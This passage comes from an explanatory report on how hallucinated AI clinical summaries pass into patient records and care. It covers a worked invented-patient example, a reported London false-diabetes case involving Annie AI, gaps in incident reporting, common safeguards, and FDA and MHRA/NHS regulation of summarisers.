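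Clinicians who have seen a striking error may be more willing to answer a survey, which would raise the percentage who report hallucinations. Those who missed every hallucination will report none, which lowers the percentage. The direction of the overall bias is therefore uncertain.

Clinicians who volunteer to try a new tool may be biased in its favor. *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* describes 22 clinicians who tried Epic summaries in outpatient practices at NYU Langone from November 2024. They had volunteered and taken part in earlier digital projects, so the researchers expected them to be more receptive than their colleagues. Their opinions of the tool's accuracy are useful for improving it, but can't be taken as the opinions of the whole hospital.

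Surveys are better at measuring what clinicians think and intend to do. In the seven-hospital evaluation, 97.8% of respondents found Epic's tool easy to use, but only 46.1% used it frequently and 45.3% expected it to make them more efficient. The survey also found that 45.9% felt comfortable relying on the summaries with little verification. That share is worryingly high for patient safety, because the detector had flagged about one in eight of the tool's claims. Yesil Science instead treats the result as evidence of distrust.

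## How errors pass from a summary into care, and what stops them

Once a clinician signs a summary, it becomes part of the record. Other clinicians act on it, coders convert its diagnoses into standard codes, and software uses those codes to send alerts and invitations. An error can then affect decisions by people who never look at the original entries.

### The invented patient after sign-off

Suppose a busy doctor signs the faulty summary of the invented kidney patient without changing it.

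| Step | What happens to the errors | What could catch them |
|---|---|---|
| Record | All five entries are correct | Nothing to catch yet |
| Summary | The model adds the three errors | A program that compares dates and values with the tables |
| Sign-off | The doctor approves the text | Opening the medication orders and laboratory results |
| Problem list (the record's list of diagnoses) | Someone adds chronic kidney disease | A doctor who asks for three months of results |
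| Coding | The diagnosis gets a standard code | A coder who looks for evidence outside the summary |
| Alerts | Software reacts to the code | A clinician who questions an unexpected alert |
| Referral | A letter takes all three errors to another clinic | A specialist who checks the original results |
| Next summary | A model reads the old summary as a source | A checker that ignores earlier generated text |

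The wrong order harms the patient when they next need a painkiller. The summary puts ibuprofen after the creatinine rise, so the next doctor has no reason to suspect it and prescribes it again. A prescribing system could warn about ibuprofen if someone had recorded a bad reaction to it, but nobody did, because the wrong order made the reaction hard to see. After sign-off, the best remaining chance to catch the problem is a blood test soon after the new prescription.

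The misread creatinine can lead to a wrong dose. Doctors often estimate how fast a man's kidneys clear creatinine, in millilitres per minute, with this formula:

clearance = (140 − age) × weight in kg / (72 × creatinine in mg/dL)

For a 70-year-old man who weighs 72 kg, the estimated clearance is 70 at a creatinine of 1.0 and 44 at 1.6. Suppose his creatinine is steady at 1.6 in May, when he needs levofloxacin, an antibiotic whose dose doctors usually reduce below a clearance of 50. A doctor who remembers from the summary that 1.6 was "normal" may give the full dose. The dose will be right, whatever the summary called the value, if the doctor puts 1.6 into the formula or a prescribing system takes it from the laboratory table.

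The unsupported diagnosis can spread furthest because it can be entered on the record's problem list. Once chronic kidney disease is on that list, a doctor may prescribe too low a dose of a drug for a patient whose kidneys work well. But the false diagnosis could also, by luck, trigger a warning against ibuprofen and so prevent the harm from the wrong order. A hospital that looked only for harm would then find neither error.

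The next summary makes the invented diagnosis harder to remove. Chronic kidney disease now appears in a signed document and on the problem list, so a faithfulness check would pass it as well documented, even though both entries come from the same invented sentence. Labelling generated text in the record would let a checker exclude it as evidence.

### A false diabetes diagnosis in London

A real case in London followed much of this path. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025, *Fortune*) reported that a healthy man in his mid-twenties who had never had diabetes received an invitation to diabetic eye screening, a yearly check for people with the disease. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the diagnosis and went through his record with him.

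The entry that introduced the diabetes was labelled "generated by Annie AI". Annie is a tool from Anima Health that suggests summaries and codes for documents arriving at general practices. The man had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis at about that time, but the entry did not mention it. Instead, it described chest pain, breathlessness and "likely angina due to coronary artery disease", along with type 2 diabetes and a list of drugs with doses. He had none of those symptoms, and other medical records that *Fortune* reviewed contradicted the entry.

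The hospital's address was also fictitious: "Health Hospital", "456 Care Road", "Health City". This looks like placeholder text from a sample letter. Annie may have summarised an example document, or made up a letter when it could not read the real one, but Nolan's report does not establish the cause.

Matthew Noble, a doctor replying for the NHS, called it a "one-off case of human error" at a practice that makes limited, supervised use of AI. He said a staff member had noticed the mistake and begun to correct it, but was distracted and saved the original version. He added that Annie only makes suggestions and that a person reviews every document. Anima Health did not respond to *Fortune*'s questions. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such human errors are "fairly inevitable" when an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries.

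The reviewer caught the error and it still entered the record, so more careful reading would not have prevented it. Better software might have, for example by discarding the original draft once someone edits it, or by asking for a second confirmation before saving a diagnosis that is new to the record.

Nolan presumes, but does not confirm, that the false entry prompted the screening invitation. The patient was also a young man with no illnesses, so he could easily tell that the diagnosis was wrong. An older patient with several real diagnoses might have accepted it.

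### Why few reports are weak evidence of safety

Public accounts this detailed are rare, and so are official reports. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK regulator, collects reports of problems with medical devices through its Yellow Card scheme. It received five reports about ambient voice tools (AI scribes) in the 12 months to the beginning of May, according to data given to the *Health Service Journal*, whose article Patient Safety Learning reproduces. The reports covered incorrect information, patient consent and errors in saving files. The last step in the London case was also an error in saving a file.

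Experts told the journal that they had expected more reports, and that many providers did not know about the scheme or were too busy to use it. If clinicians reported only one error in 1,000, five reports would mean 5,000 errors. HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* (2026) reports that England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body began investigating these tools in hospitals in August 2026, and that it also doubts the routes for reporting AI incidents are mature enough to reveal new risks.

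Patients may be the last people who can notice an error, and they can do so only if they read their records. Healthwatch England, a patient watchdog, warned in August 2026 that mistakes may stay in the record if the patient doesn't catch them, according to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*.

Ordinary software has also caused widespread errors in the NHS. Faulty code mapping in QRisk2, a heart disease risk calculator, affected 270,000 people, according to *The NHS's digital blind spot* (Grimes and Oskrochi, 2025). The paper also cites a 2018 error in Docman, a document system, after which staff had to review thousands of documents by hand. When conventional software has a fault, investigators can often find everyone affected by searching for records in which the same circumstances arose. A language model may add a false diabetes diagnosis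 to one patient's summary and misdate a drug in another's, so finding one error does little to help investigators find the rest.

### Safeguards and the errors they leave

Developers can try to prevent the errors, make them easier to see, or stop them from spreading. The table shows what six common safeguards would do for the invented patient if they worked as designed.

| Safeguard | Ibuprofen placed after the rise | Creatinine of 1.6 called "normal" | Chronic kidney disease |
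|---|---|---|---|
| Code inserts laboratory values and their high or low labels | Untouched | Prevented in the inserted text | Untouched |
| Code builds the timeline from timestamps | Prevented in the timeline | Untouched | Untouched |
| Each claim links to its source | Visible if the reader compares two dates | Visible if the source includes the range | Visible, because no source supports it |
| Inferred diagnoses carry a label | Untouched | Untouched | Shown as an inference |
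| A second model checks the draft | Easily missed | Caught if the checker has the range | Usually caught |
| Software cannot write to structured fields | Untouched | Untouched | Kept off the problem list, but still in the text |

A program can copy a laboratory value, with its unit, date and label, from the laboratory table, as Hartman and colleagues did for emergency handoff notes. This prevents copying errors, but the model may still write "kidney function was normal" beside a value marked high, so the developer also has to check the model's own sentences. Lee and colleagues found that code made o4-mini much more accurate, but they tested it on answering questions, not writing summaries, so the evidence for summaries is indirect.

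**Timelines.** All five of the invented patient's entries have dates, so a program could put ibuprofen between the two creatinine results without using a model. Real records are harder to put in order. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, rows from the hospital's tables improved the order of events only slightly. A timeline built only from timestamps would also leave out any symptom recorded only in the notes.

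Source links have the largest measured effect on readers, although Kambhamettu and colleagues tested them with short notes and readers who were not clinicians. Links help least when a summary puts two events in the wrong order, because both linked entries are genuine.

A summary could label any diagnosis the model has inferred, for example "possible chronic kidney disease, inferred from creatinine, not documented by a clinician". A model asked to label its own inferences may miss some, so it is safer to have a program compare every diagnosis in the draft with the existing problem list and label any that are new. This would have marked both the diabetes and the angina in the London case. Clinicians might still accept a labelled diagnosis, and the experiments on their reviews did not test such labels.

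A second model that checks the summary can drop the word "then" when it splits the summary into claims, and its false alarms take up reviewers' time. In the small test by Bedi and colleagues, flags did not clearly help clinicians correct hallucinated sentences.

**Blocked write-back.** If software can't add diagnoses, drugs or codes to structured fields, a person has to enter them. By Noble's account, Annie already worked this way, and the false diabetes diagnosis still got through. Asking the reviewer to confirm each new diagnosis separately would be a stronger barrier than one button that saves everything. It wouldn't stop the ibuprofen or creatinine errors, because those spread through the text that people read.

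### When US rules treat a summariser as a medical device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Its current guidance on software that supports clinicians' decisions is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January. Such software is not a device if it meets all four of these legal criteria.

| Criterion | What it means for a summariser |
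|---|---|
| It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns | It may use a creatinine result from the record, but not a stream of readings from a glucose monitor |
| It displays or analyses medical information | Notes, test results and discharge summaries qualify |
| It supports a health professional's decision without directing it | It may list possible causes of a raised creatinine |
| The professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations | The sources must be clear, and there must be time to check them |

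The guidance gives "patient data reports and summaries (e.g., discharge papers)" as an example of functions that can meet the criteria. The two specific cases it describes are software that recommends assessments before discharge and software that gathers follow-up instructions. Neither is quite the same as a language model that condenses a whole record.

Software that gives one specific diagnosis normally fails the third criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, highlights the example of a tool that turns a radiologist's written findings into a proposed summary with a diagnosis for a professional to review, which is close to summarisation. A tool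 designed to diagnose chronic kidney disease from the invented patient's six days of results should not qualify for this exception, because a temporary injury is a better explanation for those results.

The FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. A tool that recommends treatment during an emergency handover could therefore be a device, even if the same tool would not be one in an outpatient clinic.

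The fourth criterion concerns whether clinicians can check the output, but they may not do so. The FDA acknowledges automation bias and recommends that the output point out missing or unexpected data. For the invented patient, it could usefully warn that the creatinine results cover only six days. But in the experiments on clinicians, many errors remained after review even when the record was open.

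The FDA is considering more detailed tests. In August 2026 it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that proposes no change in policy. Comments were due by 19 October, and Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency received hundreds.

The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices lists ten areas for testing, according to a summary by the consultancy Innolitics, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). One area covers unit conversions, implausible values and doses adjusted for kidney function, so it would address part of the creatinine problem. Another treats false confidence as a safety failure, which is relevant to the unsupported diagnosis. None of the ten is specifically about the order of events. The paper covers only products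 that count as devices, which may exclude many summarisers.

### UK guidance since July 2026

The MHRA, the UK regulator, published *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* on 29 July 2026. It covers products that use speech, including those that also draw on the patient's record. Whether a product is a medical device depends on the purpose its manufacturer states in its instructions, labels and advertising.

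| Product | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Summarises a consultation for a clinician to review | No |
| Drafts a discharge summary from the record for review | No |
| Suggests codes for conditions that someone named in the conversation | No |
| Summarises a consultation, but the advertising promises to guide diagnosis | Yes |
| Suggests diagnoses based on test results | Yes |
| Saves notes and orders tests without review | Yes |

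A tool designed to infer chronic kidney disease from creatinine results is a medical device. A discharge tool that adds the same diagnosis by mistake can remain outside the device rules, even though the risk to the patient is the same, because the MHRA does not think unintended outputs in themselves give a product a new purpose. The MHRA expects manufacturers to reduce hallucinations through design before they resort to warnings, but it leaves non-device products to other guidance.

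The new position is looser than NHS England's earlier one. In June 2025, NHS England required voice tools that summarise to have at least Class 1 device status, the lowest class, according to the text quoted by Anima (2025). *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a November 2025 review, identified 118 AI scribes marketed in the UK, nine of which explicitly claimed that status. Since July 2026, a voice product that only summarises for a clinician's review has not needed device status.

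NHS safety standards apply to all digital products, whether or not they are medical devices, so The Next Web goes too far in concluding that there is no England-wide oversight of these tools. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* requires the supplier to provide a safety case and the hospital or practice to write its own, with a log of hazards and a plan for monitoring. Users have to approve the output before anyone acts on it. Under the guidance, organisations should also audit their notes and collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer.

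Enforcement is weaker than this list suggests. Suppliers certify themselves for the national registry, and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete. Doctors' organisations want more evidence before wider use. Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* describes their concerns about a tool that Chelsea and Westminster Hospital has used since August 2025. The NHS plans to introduce the tool nationally.

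None of these US or UK documents requires separate tests for wrong chronology, misread laboratory values and unsupported diagnoses. The NHS guidance comes closest. It tells buyers to ask suppliers for rates of errors and omissions, and warns that a tool may record a patient's hypothetical statement as a confirmed diagnosis. A supplier could still answer with one overall error rate, even if its summaries often misstate whether a patient took a drug before or after a blood test.

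An English hospital can ask for more, because it writes its own hazard log. It could list "summary says a drug was started after the abnormal result instead of before" as a separate hazard, test for it before buying the tool and repeat the test after every model change.
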